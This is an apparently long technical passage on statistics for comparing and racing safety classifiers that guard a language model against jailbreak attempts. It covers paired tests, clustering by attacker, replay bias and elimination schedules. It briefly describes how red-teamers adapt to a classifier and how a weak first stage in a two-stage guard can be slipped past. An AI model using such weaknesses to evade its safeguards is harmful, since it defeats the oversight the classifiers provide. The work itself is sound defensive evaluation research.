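*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own score. For candidates at 5% and 8%, this rule of thumb gives a variance between 0.048 and 0.074. The 0.049 in the example is at the favourable end, and a saving nearer 1.6 would also be normal. Wang's data come from tasks such as mathematics and programming, so a developer should check how much the candidates' results overlap on a few dozen attack prompts before relying on the rule.

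The overlap will probably be smaller between a probe and a fine-tuned classifier than between two fine-tuned classifiers, given the correlations that Cunningham and colleagues measured. If so, the candidates that work best together also take the most prompts to compare.

### Recorded answers and new answers

Wang separates two sources of random error: data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a gap between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. Pairing and also averaging several answers per question reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

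Recorded exchanges don't have this kind of prediction noise, because every candidate reads the same answer. In Abdulkadir's project, a looser filter appeared to stop more attacks than a stricter one, which could not happen with recorded exchanges.

When the guarded system does write a new answer for each candidate, averaging over several answers costs extra gradings. Let $D$ be the data noise per prompt, $E$ the prediction noise, and $K$ the number of answers per prompt. With $G$ gradings per candidate, the developer can test $G/K$ prompts, and the variance of the difference is

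$$\frac{D + E/K}{G/K} = \frac{KD + E}{G}.$$

This is smallest at $K = 1$. A developer with enough attack prompts should therefore use each grading on a new prompt, and repeat prompts only when new prompts are harder to get than gradings.

### McNemar's test for two candidates

Suppose A and B face the same 400 prompts and, exactly as in the example, A misses 20 and B misses 32. Both miss 16 of the same prompts, B alone misses another 16, and A alone misses 4. McNemar's test uses only the 20 discordant prompts, those on which the two candidates had different results.

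If A and B were equally good, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to go against either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that 20 tosses give a split of 16 to 4 or a more uneven one, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{2 \times 6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.012.$$

This is well below 5%. If the 20 and 32 misses had come from separate sets of 400 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.085. With only 200 shared prompts, the expected split would be 8 to 2 and the p-value would be 0.11.

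The exact test gives false findings less often than its nominal limit allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often several versions of the test give a false finding when the two options are equally good. With a nominal limit of 5%, the exact version did so at most 3.7% of the time, and less than 3% in most situations. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of $0.0118 - 0.0046 \approx 0.007$.

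The mid-p version doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%, though the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 situations that Fagerland and colleagues tried. Those situations had at most 100 pairs, and the two results in each pair agreed much less often than A's and B's do here. The mid-p version is a sensible choice for pruning, where a developer can tolerate a slightly higher error rate, but a developer who needs a guaranteed limit should use the exact test.

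### Cochran's Q for several candidates

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more candidates on the same prompts. It tests whether all of them could have the same miss rate. For $K$ candidates, let $R_i$ be the number of prompts that candidate $i$ misses, $C_j$ the number of candidates that miss prompt $j$, and $M$ the total number of misses. In the form given in *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012), the statistic is

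$$Q = \frac{K(K-1)\sum_i (R_i - M/K)^2}{\sum_j C_j (K - C_j)}.$$

The numerator of Cochran's Q grows as the candidates' totals differ more. The denominator measures how much the candidates disagree on each prompt, so a prompt that they all stop or all miss adds nothing to it. Tate and Brown, in *Note on the Cochran Q test*, found that overlooking this was the most common mistake in textbook accounts of the test.

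Take the best candidate and its three rivals at 8% on 400 prompts, with 20 misses for the best and 32 for each rival. Suppose all four stop 350 prompts and all four miss 14. The other 36 prompts divide as follows:

| Who misses the prompt | Prompts | $C_j(4-C_j)$ for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate and two rivals | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Only the best candidate | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All three rivals | 6 | 3 | 18 |
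| Two rivals | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| One rival | 18 | 3 | 54 |

The average number of misses is 29, so the squared distances from it sum to $9^2 + 3 \times 3^2 = 108$, and

$$Q = \frac{4 \times 3 \times 108}{114} \approx 11.4.$$

If the candidates were equally good, $Q$ would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $K - 1 = 3$ degrees of freedom and would exceed 11.4 about 1% of the time. The approximation is good enough when the table has at least 24 entries, and this table has 144, counting only the 36 prompts on which the candidates disagreed.

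A significant $Q$ is evidence that the candidates are not all equal, but it doesn't identify the better ones. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests following it with McNemar tests on each pair, at a stricter threshold. Four candidates make six pairs, so dividing 5% by six gives a threshold of 0.8%. The best candidate's exact p-value against each rival is 1.2%, which is above the threshold, but its mid-p value is 0.7%, which is below it.

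$Q$ would be of little use for comparing all 16 candidates. Half of them have a miss rate four times the best one's, so $Q$ would almost always be significant and the developer would learn nothing about the top four. $Q$ is more useful near the end, for checking whether the remaining candidates differ enough to justify choosing between them on miss rate. If they don't, the developer can choose on computing cost or false refusals.

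### When one person wrote many of the prompts

McNemar's test and Cochran's Q treat the prompts as independent, which recorded attacks rarely are. If ten variations of one trick all get past candidate B, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Suppose 20 people wrote 20 prompts each, and one person using one trick wrote 12 of the 16 prompts that only B missed. Eight other people wrote the remaining four and the four that only A missed. Without the first person's prompts, A and B would have four such misses each. The McNemar test on all the prompts still gives p = 0.012 because it ignores who wrote each prompt.

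A developer can allow for this by resampling attackers. The developer draws 20 attackers at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, takes all the prompts of each attacker drawn, and calculates the difference in miss rates. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on who took part. In this example, about 36% of the draws leave out the person with the trick, and in those draws the average difference is zero.

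A formula gives nearly the same answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts it from the social sciences for language-model tests with related questions. If $d_{ic}$ is the score of prompt $i$ from attacker $c$ (+1, −1 or 0, as before), $\bar d$ the average score and $n$ the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

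The inner sum adds up each attacker's scores before squaring, so 12 results in the same direction from one person raise the standard error much more than 12 from different people. Here the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if the prompts were independent. The observed gap of 3 points is therefore only one standard error, which is weak evidence.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, but only 10% larger than the naive one on a second test with shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its test contains several paraphrases of each. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered comparisons directly from the output of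 common evaluation programs.

Both methods need a fair number of attackers. With only five or six, the estimated standard error is unreliable, and thousands more prompts from the same people won't help much. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people produced their 7,000 exchanges, so the precision of the 1.4% is hard to judge. If the exchanges were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.1% to 1.7%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. Developers who record attacks should store an identifier for each attacker and, if possible, for each trick, since two people may copy the same one from the internet.

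### Labelling only the disagreements

Each recorded exchange needs only one label, which can be used to score every candidate. A developer who only wants to measure the difference between two candidates can leave most exchanges unlabelled.

An exchange counts as a miss if its answer is harmful and the candidate lets it through. If A and B both block an exchange, neither has missed it. If both let it through, it is a miss for both or for neither, depending on the label, and it cancels when the developer subtracts one total from the other. With $N$ recorded attacks, the difference in miss rates is therefore

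$$\frac{(\text{harmful, only B lets through}) - (\text{harmful, only A lets through})}{N}.$$

Suppose A and B give different verdicts on 250 of 7,000 exchanges. People read those 250 and find 60 harmful answers that only B let through and 25 that only A let through. B therefore missed 35 more attacks than A, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. Labelling all 7,000 exchanges would have given exactly the same difference. The other 165 answers were harmless and don't affect the miss rate. McNemar's test also uses only the counts of 60 and 25.

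People have to read every exchange on which the candidates disagree, and this set grows with each candidate added. One very poor candidate can add hundreds of exchanges. If a candidate's verdicts differ sharply from the others', the developer can first label a small random sample of its disagreements and drop it if most of them are misses.

Estimating the miss rate itself takes more labels, because it includes the harmful answers that every candidate let through. The developer can estimate how many there are by labelling a random sample of the exchanges that every candidate passed. The shortcut does not work in the running example, because the guarded system writes a new answer for each candidate.

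### Prompts that were kept because they beat one classifier

The main objection to replay is that the recorded attacks are biased against the classifier they were collected on. Developers tend to save the attacks that succeed, so the pool consists of prompts that this classifier missed, and the other candidates look better by comparison.

The bias can reverse a ranking. For example, among 10,000 attack prompts written without either candidate in mind, with the same rates as before, A misses 500, B misses 800, and both miss the same 400. If the developer keeps only the 500 that A missed, A has a miss rate of 100% and B has one of 80%, so B looks better although it is worse. If the developer instead keeps the 800 that B missed, A misses half of them and B misses all of them, which exaggerates A's advantage.

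The same thing can happen with attacks from ordinary use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a team at the security company Sangfor tests a guardrail that it updates continually. Six of the team's nine test sets contain harmful requests that the guardrail had let through while deployed. Any new version will tend to look better than the old one on these sets, because the old one had already failed on them. The other three sets recreate about 1,500 attacks from published research, which the team uses to check that the improvement extends beyond its own traffic.

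Replaying attacks recorded against A can also put a third candidate at a disadvantage. If candidate C has the same base model and training data as A, it will probably miss many of the prompts that got past A, while a probe with different weaknesses will stop more of them. This may have helped the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' replay, if the red-teamers had been looking for ways past fine-tuned classifiers. The paper doesn't say enough about where the exchanges came from to show how large any such effect was.

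Saving the failed attempts too removes the bias that comes from keeping only successes. This takes some extra work, because when a classifier blocks an attack, the log has no complete answer to label. After the campaign, the developer can send each blocked prompt to the guarded model with the classifiers switched off and record the answer.

But even a complete record reflects how the attackers adapted to the classifier they were attacking. They drop the tricks it blocks and develop the ones that get through, so the later prompts concentrate on its particular weaknesses. In a replay, nobody has searched for the new candidate's weaknesses in this way, and they may be just as bad.

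### Collecting a fairer pool

A developer can reduce this problem by having people attack every candidate for the same number of hours and pooling all the attempts. The effort has to be equal because collecting 50 successful attacks against each candidate would hide the differences between them. Finding 50 against a strong candidate might take ten times as many hours as finding 50 against a weak one.

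If testers write 25 prompts against each of 16 candidates, the pool has 400 prompts. Running every candidate on the whole pool gives 400 results on prompts aimed at the candidate being tested and 6,000 on prompts aimed at other candidates. The developer can then compare the miss rates for the two groups. If they are 15% and 10%, replaying old attacks gives a miss rate about a third lower than the developer should expect against attackers who adapt. However, the short sessions that produce 25 prompts will mostly find the easier attacks, since the one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours.

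It costs less to collect attacks against the model with no classifier guarding it. The pool then favours no candidate, even if the developer keeps only the successful attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) builds its fixed pool in roughly this way, to train and test models that resist attacks without a classifier. It takes one jailbreak for each of 200 harmful requests and has a language model write replacements until more than 90% of the training requests have an attack that works on the undefended model. Using one prompt per request also avoids long runs of near-identical prompts. But attackers who face no classifier have no reason to hide their requests from one, so good candidates may stop nearly every attack in the pool, leaving too few misses to rank them.

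### Pruning by replay, approval by live attack

A replay gives better evidence against a candidate than for it. Attackers could reuse any recorded attack that gets past a candidate, so a high miss rate on a varied pool is a good reason to drop that candidate, while a low miss rate shows only that it stops attacks people have already thought of. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an example of a weakness that old attacks may not reveal. In a two-stage system, an attacker who learns to make a prompt look harmless to the weak first stage never has to get past the stronger second one. Red-teamers who were attacking a different system had no reason to look for such prompts.

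Some good candidates will still do badly because they resemble the classifier that the attackers were working on. To avoid losing them, a developer can drop only candidates that are far behind, and only after checking that they are also behind on the prompts aimed at other classifiers. In the running example, the eight candidates at 20% would quickly fail this check, while the ranking of the four at 5% and 8% might differ from one pool of prompts to another.

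Anthropic used its replay in a similar way. It based its production system on the combination of probe and classifier that did best on the recorded exchanges, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and then ran a separate paid campaign against that system. The campaign found too few vulnerabilities to confirm that the replay had ranked the candidates correctly, but it let attackers look for weaknesses that no recording could contain.

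## Racing: dropping a candidate once it is shown to be worse

Racing gives the developer a rule for deciding when a candidate is far enough behind to drop. The developer tests all remaining candidates on the same attack prompts, a few at a time, and drops a candidate as soon as a statistical test or confidence bound shows that it is worse than another. The number of gradings per candidate is not fixed in advance. A very weak candidate is dropped after a few dozen or a few hundred gradings, while the strong ones stay until the evidence separates them or the money runs out.

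### Hoeffding Races

*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1994) describes a way to choose among many prediction models without running every model on every test item. At each step, the method draws an item at random, runs all the remaining models on it, and updates each model's average error, which for a safety classifier would be its miss rate. It then puts a confidence interval around each average and drops any model whose lower limit is above the best model's upper limit. If the items run out before only one model remains, the method returns all the models it could not separate.

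The width of the interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent results within a known range. If the range has width $B$, $n$ is the number of items and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true average, the interval extends on each side by

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For gradings $B$ is 1, because a candidate either misses the attack or doesn't.

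Maron and Moore compared the race with full testing on six problems, allowing a 1% chance of dropping the best model.

| Problem | Models at the start | Models left | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm control | 95 | 6 | 83% |
| Cooling load of a building | 189 | 40 | 74% |
| Artificial data with jumps | 95 | 29 | 47% |
| Electricity pricing | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| Protein structure | 95 | 60 | 26% |
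| Pool shots | 95 | 75 | 10% |

The remaining models always included the one that full testing would have chosen. The saving was large when a few models were clearly better than the rest, and small when most models performed about equally well.

### Hoeffding's formula in the running example

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of error and divides it equally among the 16 candidates, so that $\delta = 0.05/16 \approx 0.0031$. The intervals around 5% and 8% stop overlapping when each extends 1.5 percentage points or less on either side. Solving the formula for $n$ gives

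$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.003125)}{2 \times 0.015^2} \approx \frac{6.46}{0.00045} \approx 14{,}400$$

gradings for each candidate, which is four and a half times the entire budget of 3,200. Even the candidates at 20% are hard to drop. Separating them from the best one takes about 570 gradings each, or 9,200 for all sixteen. If every candidate gets 200, the intervals extend almost 13 points on each side, so those around 5% and 20% still overlap. A Hoeffding race would normally spend the whole budget without dropping anyone.

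The formula is so demanding because it uses only the range of the results. It therefore has to allow for a miss rate of 50%, where the variance of yes-or-no results is highest, at 0.25. At a miss rate of 5%, the variance is only 0.0475.

### Using the variance, and using pairs

An empirical Bernstein bound replaces most of the range with the variance $\hat V$ observed in the sample. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version by Maurer and Pontil. For results in a range of width $R$, the true average exceeds the observed one by more than

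$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. The first term is small when the results vary little. The second allows for the error in estimating the variance from the same sample, and it shrinks faster than the first as $n$ grows.

The developer can also apply either bound to paired differences, scoring each shared prompt +1, −1 or 0. The table gives the gradings needed per candidate if the developer checks the results only once and accepts a 5% overall chance of error. As in the earlier example, it assumes that the best candidate and its rival both miss the same 4% of the prompts and that the best alone misses another 1%. The paired rows divide the 5% among the best candidate's 15 comparisons.

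| Bound | 5% against 8% | 5% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, separate intervals | 14,400 | 570 |
| Hoeffding, paired differences | 12,700 | 510 |
| Empirical Bernstein, separate intervals | 5,800 | 610 |
| Empirical Bernstein, paired differences | 2,250 | 380 |

Pairing hardly helps with Hoeffding's formula, because the formula ignores the lower variance and pairing doubles the range from 1 to 2. Together, pairing and the Bernstein bound cut the number of gradings needed for the close rivals by a factor of more than six. For candidates that are far apart, the Bernstein bound on separate intervals needs slightly more gradings than Hoeffding's, because its second term is large in small samples. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports that replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound significantly improved results in experiments with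 races.

Both bounds work for any results within a known range, such as severity scores. For yes-or-no gradings, the exact McNemar test is tighter and also has a guaranteed error rate. On 100 shared prompts, a candidate with a 20% miss rate would on average miss 16 that the best candidate catches and catch 1 that the best candidate misses. With those counts, the one-sided p-value is 0.00014, far below the 0.0033 allowed for each of 15 comparisons. About 100 gradings per candidate can therefore be enough to drop the worse one, compared with 380 for the best bound in the table.

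### F-Race

In *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002), Birattari, Stützle and colleagues introduced F-Race, which uses a statistical test instead of a bound to decide which candidates to drop. They used it to find the best settings for a program that searches for short round trips through several hundred cities. Some maps need longer trips than others whatever the settings, so they compared settings only within each map, for the same reason that a developer compares classifiers on the same prompts.

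After each new map, F-Race ranks the remaining configurations from the shortest trip to the longest and adds up each one's ranks over all maps so far. The Friedman test then checks whether the rank sums differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, every configuration stays. If they do, F-Race compares each configuration with the best-ranked one and drops those that are significantly worse. With $K$ configurations, $n$ maps, $r_{lj}$ the rank of configuration $j$ on map $l$, and $R_j$ its rank sum, the Friedman statistic is

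$$T = \frac{(K-1)\sum_j \left(R_j - \frac{n(K+1)}{2}\right)^2}{\sum_l \sum_j r_{lj}^2 - \frac{nK(K+1)^2}{4}}.$$

If all rankings are equally likely, $T$ approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as Cochran's Q.

Birattari and colleagues ran 256 configurations once on each of 400 maps, which took about 12 days of computing. They then simulated 1,000 races from the stored results, shuffling the maps each time. Each race could use 1,280 runs, enough to try all 256 configurations on only five maps. They compared F-Race with two races based on paired t-tests. One of these used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

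| Race | Configurations left, on average | Maps each of these had faced |
|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| Paired t-tests, no correction | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Paired t-tests, Bonferroni correction | 253.8 | 5 |

On maps not used in the race, F-Race's winners did significantly better than the winners from the other two. Testing all 256 configurations on as many maps as F-Race reached would have taken about 55 hours instead of 3.5. Birattari and colleagues found no significant difference between the winners of that full test and F-Race's winners.

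For yes-or-no gradings, ranking the candidates adds nothing to counting their misses. If 3 of 16 candidates miss a prompt, the 13 that stop it share an average rank of 7 and the other three share an average rank of 15. The difference between the two average ranks is always half the number of candidates, here 8, so the Friedman statistic equals Cochran's Q. Ranks become useful when graders give scores, such as the number of target questions answered during an attack.

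F-Race does not guarantee that the best candidate survives, because it repeats the test after every map at the same significance level without correcting for the number of tests. The risk was worth taking in this experiment, since 1,280 runs spread over 256 configurations allowed an average of only five runs each, and the race with the Bonferroni correction dropped only about two configurations before its time ran out. A developer choosing between 16 classifiers has more gradings per candidate and more to lose from dropping the best one.

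### Why repeated looks cause false eliminations

Suppose two candidates are equally good and the developer tests for a difference between them after 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 shared prompts, each time at the 5% level. The chance that at least one of the five tests shows a difference is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate sets of prompts because each test includes all the earlier results. With ten tests the chance is nearly 20%, as Klim McPherson calculated for medical trials in a 1974 article described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

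Mistakes of this kind matter more in a race than in a final comparison, because a dropped candidate gets no more gradings and so cannot recover. Dropping one of two equal candidates does no harm, but a candidate that is only slightly better than its rivals can be dropped in the same way. The best of sixteen candidates is compared with 15 others at every look, and any of those comparisons could wrongly eliminate it.

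The developer can prevent this by using a stricter level at each look, chosen so that the total stays at 5%. The simplest way is to divide the 5% equally, which gives 1% for each of five looks. That is stricter than necessary because the looks share data, a point *Sequential methods and trial protocols* makes about standard corrections for multiple tests. An exact calculation gives about 1.6% for each of five looks, and McPherson's gives 1.07% for each of ten, compared with 0.5% under equal division. With either method, the developer has to fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

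Maron and Moore divide their allowance equally over every model and every item, since they check the intervals after each item. They call the resulting bound extremely pessimistic. In Maron and Moore, in *The Racing Algorithm*, a later paper, they explain why: an average that is wrong after 100 items will probably still be wrong after 101, but the division counts these as two separate risks. In the running example, checking after every grading raises the requirement for the close rivals from 14,400 gradings per candidate to about 38,000. Checking only after every 1,000 brings it down to about 21,000. Having few looks also suits human graders, who usually return their work in batches. (A developer who wants to look at unplanned times can use e-values, which come up in the section on certifying miss rates.)

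### Successive Elimination and the gaps between candidates

The allowed chance of error can't be divided equally among the looks when nobody knows how long the race will last. In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) instead shrink the allowance at each look, making it proportional to $1/t^2$ after $t$ tests of each candidate. The sum $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total chance of error stays limited even if the race never ends.

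Their procedure, Successive Elimination, tests every remaining candidate once per round. With $K$ candidates, an overall error allowance $\delta$ and a constant $c$ slightly above 4, it calculates

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(cKt^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

and drops every candidate whose observed rate is worse than the leader's by $2\alpha_t$ or more. If one candidate is truly the best, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ it survives, all the others eventually drop out, and the total number of tests is at most a constant times

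$$\sum_{i=2}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between candidate $i$ and the best.

The gap matters so much because it is squared. In the running example, $1/\Delta^2$ is about 1,110 for a rival at 8%, 204 for a candidate at 12% and 44 for one at 20%. Ignoring the logarithm, the three close rivals account for 74% of the sum of these terms. The eight weakest candidates together account for only 8%, although they receive half of the gradings under equal allocation.

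The procedure's constants make it impractical for human grading. With $\delta = 0.05$, and if each candidate misses at its true rate, it would need about 137,000 gradings per candidate to drop a rival at 8%, and about 4,200 to drop one at 20%. Even-Dar and colleagues wanted a proof that covers any results between 0 and 1 and a race of any length. A developer can use their way of spreading the allowance with a tighter test.

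### A race that fits the budget

Suppose the developer plans four looks, after 100, 200, 300 and 400 shared prompts, and at each one uses the exact McNemar test to check whether any candidate is worse than another. The best candidate has 15 rivals and there are four looks, so it could be lost in 60 ways. Dividing 5% by 60 gives a one-sided threshold of 0.00083 for each test. If the misses exactly match the true rates, with the same overlaps as before, the race goes like this:

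| Prompts so far | Candidates tested | Total gradings | Weakest candidate's split with the best | One-sided p | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 16 to 1 | 0.00014 | the eight at 20% |
| 200 | 8 | 2,400 | 16 to 2 | 0.00066 | the four at 12% |
| 300 | 4 | 2,800 | 12 to 3 | 0.018 | none |
| 400 | 4 | 3,200 | 16 to 4 | 0.006 | none |

The race uses exactly the budget and gives each finalist 400 gradings instead of 200. It doesn't prove which of the four is best, but if the developer picks the one with the fewest misses, the choice will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, compared with up to 7% when the sixteen candidates are all tested on the same 200 prompts.

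In practice, some worse candidates would survive by chance. A candidate at 20% has roughly a one-in-four chance of surviving the first look, and one at 12% survives the second almost half the time. Each survivor uses another 100 gradings, so the finalists would end up with closer to 300 gradings than 400, and the chance of a wrong choice would be about 2%.

A flexible budget would help more. If the developer had planned the last look for 880 prompts instead of 400, each rival at 8% would have about an 80% chance of dropping out. In the tidy version of the race, this takes about 5,100 gradings in total, compared with about 14,000 if every candidate were graded on all 880 prompts. But the developer can't know the total beforehand, because it depends on the gaps between candidates. If the budget is fixed, a schedule that sets how many candidates to drop in each round is easier to plan, and the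 next section describes several.

The order of the prompts also matters. Maron and Moore draw their items at random, and Birattari and colleagues assume that each map is an independent draw. A developer who sends prompts in the order in which people wrote them may test only one attacker's favourite technique in the first round, and drop a good candidate that is weak against it. Shuffling the prompts before the race avoids this, though the thresholds above still treat prompts from the same person as independent.

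### Near-ties, and how a margin helps

Racing works well in red teaming when many candidates are clearly bad. It stalls when the remaining ones are nearly equal, and low miss rates make this worse because there are few misses to compare. Suppose two candidates have miss rates of 5% and 5.5%, with 0.5% of prompts missed only by the first and 1% only by the second. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 4,700 shared prompts, even for a single comparison at the two-sided 5% level. Candidates that differ only in a smoothing window or a training setting could easily be this close.

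Moore and Lee, in *Efficient Algorithms for Minimizing Cross Validation Error* (1994), had the same problem with prediction models, where two nearly identical models could stay in a race until the data ran out. They replaced Hoeffding's formula with a calculation that assumes the errors follow a bell curve. They also set a margin of indifference, a difference too small to matter, and dropped a model once they were confident that it did not beat some other model by more than that margin. A second version of the race applied the same rule to paired differences. Each race had 20 models.

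| Data | Full testing | Race with a margin | Same, with paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards robot | 5,060 evaluations | 2,464 | 1,049 |
| Juggling robot | 19,440 evaluations | 2,558 | 882 |

All the races selected the model with the lowest error, but their prediction errors were continuous numbers. The method is risky for rare misses graded yes or no. Moore and Lee point out that two identical models would show a difference of zero every time, so the paired race could drop one of them after perhaps fewer than ten items. But two classifiers with miss rates of 5% and 8% and the usual overlap agree on all of the first ten prompts about 60% of the time. The observed variance is then zero, and a bell-curve calculation would treat two different candidates as the same. A developer who uses a margin with yes-or-no gradings should set a minimum number of prompts or use an exact method.

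Using a margin to drop candidates can also let small losses add up. With a margin of one point, a candidate at 5.9% may eliminate the best one at 5%, and one at 6.8% may then eliminate the candidate at 5.9%. Even-Dar and colleagues avoid this by dropping candidates only when they are shown to be worse and using the margin only to decide when to stop. The race ends once every survivor has had enough tests to show, with the chosen confidence, that the leader is within the margin of the best. The number of tests needed for the near-ties then depends on the margin rather than on the tiny gaps between them.

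For the candidates at 5% and 5.5%, showing that the second is at most 3 points worse than the first takes about 300 shared prompts, while showing that it is worse at all takes 4,700.

The developer should choose the margin before the race and judge it by how many more attacks would succeed. A margin of 3 percentage points allows 60% more successful attacks if the best candidate misses 5% of attacks, and four times as many if it misses 1%. At low miss rates, a ratio is therefore a better margin than a number of points. For example, the developer could require that the chosen candidate let through at most 1.5 times as many attacks as the best. This margin narrows in points as miss rates fall, so it takes more gradings to meet for the strongest candidates.

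## Dividing a fixed budget among fewer and fewer candidates

An elimination schedule, unlike a race, uses a fixed number of gradings, because the developer decides in advance how many candidates to drop in each round and how many gradings the others get. The developer needs no significance threshold and drops the candidates that have missed the most attacks. The disadvantages are that the developer must drop candidates on schedule even when their results barely differ, and gets no estimate of how reliable the final choice is.

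### Sequential Halving and Successive Rejects

Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced Sequential Halving in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013). The method divides the budget equally among the rounds, and each round's share equally among the remaining candidates. After each round, the worse half drops out. The running example has 16 candidates and 3,200 gradings, so it takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ rounds of 800 gradings each.

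| Round | Candidates | New gradings for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 350 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 750 |

The original version scores candidates in each round using only that round's results, which simplifies the proof. A developer should add up the results of all rounds, because otherwise the final choice is based on 400 gradings per finalist instead of 750.

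Successive Rejects drops one candidate at a time. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed it in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010). With $K$ candidates and $T$ gradings, each remaining candidate has received

$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{T-K}{K+1-k} \right\rceil, \qquad L = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i$$

gradings by the end of round $k$, when the worst one leaves. The brackets mean rounding up, and subtracting $K$ from the budget leaves room for this. For 16 candidates $L$ is about 2.88. The first candidate leaves after 70 gradings, the eighth after 123 and the twelfth after 222, and the last two get 553 each.

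The next table compares how the methods divide the budget if candidates drop out in the order of their true miss rates.

| Method | Gradings of the eight at 20% | Gradings of the four at 12% | Gradings of the top four | Gradings of each finalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Successive Rejects | 737 | 704 | 1,752 | 553 |
| Sequential Halving | 400 | 600 | 2,200 | 750 |

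When each candidate gets separate prompts, the 3-point gap between the best candidate and a rival at 8% is 1.2 standard errors under equal allocation, 2.0 under Successive Rejects and 2.4 under Sequential Halving. On shared prompts, with the overlap assumed earlier, the figures are 1.9, 3.2 and 3.7.

Halving is also easier to organise with human graders because it needs only four rounds of grading. Successive Rejects needs fifteen, and the graders have to finish each one before the developer knows which candidates to grade next.

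### Losing the best candidate early

The extra gradings for the finalists help only if the best candidate survives the earlier rounds. In the first round of halving, the best candidate misses 2.5 of its 50 prompts on average, and a candidate with a 20% miss rate misses 10. The best candidate drops out only if at least eight others rank above it. Seven rivals have miss rates of 8% or 12%, so at least one candidate at 20% would also have to beat it. With separate prompts and ties broken at random, the chance that the best candidate drops out is about 0.6%.

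The third round is riskier. The best candidate typically faces the three rivals at 8%, and it drops out if two of them have fewer misses after 350 gradings each, which happens a little over 2% of the time. Over all four rounds, the chance of choosing the wrong candidate is roughly 5%, compared with 25% under equal allocation. On shared prompts, it is probably below 1%, compared with up to 7% under equal allocation. Successive Rejects gives the finalists fewer gradings than halving does but removes rivals more cautiously, so it does about as well in this example.

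### What the error bounds depend on

Both methods come with proven limits on the chance of a wrong choice. The limits depend on a measure of hardness calculated from the gaps. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in miss rate between the best candidate and the one in position $i$ of the true ranking, the hardness is

$$H_2 = \max_{i \geq 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Successive Rejects should eliminate the candidate in position $i$ when about $i$ candidates remain. By then, it has given each of them roughly $T/(i \ln K)$ gradings. Detecting a gap of $\Delta_i$ takes a number of gradings proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$. For the elimination to happen on time, $T$ must therefore be at least proportional to $\ln K \times i/\Delta_i^2$, and the position with the largest value of $i/\Delta_i^2$ determines the required budget.

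In the running example, the candidates that miss 8% of attacks give $4/0.03^2 \approx 4{,}440$, those that miss 12% give about 1,630, and those that miss 20% give about 710. The hardness is the largest of these values, 4,440, so it would stay the same if the eight weakest candidates missed 30% of attacks instead of 20%.

For Successive Rejects, the chance of a wrong choice is at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{L\,H_2}\right).$$

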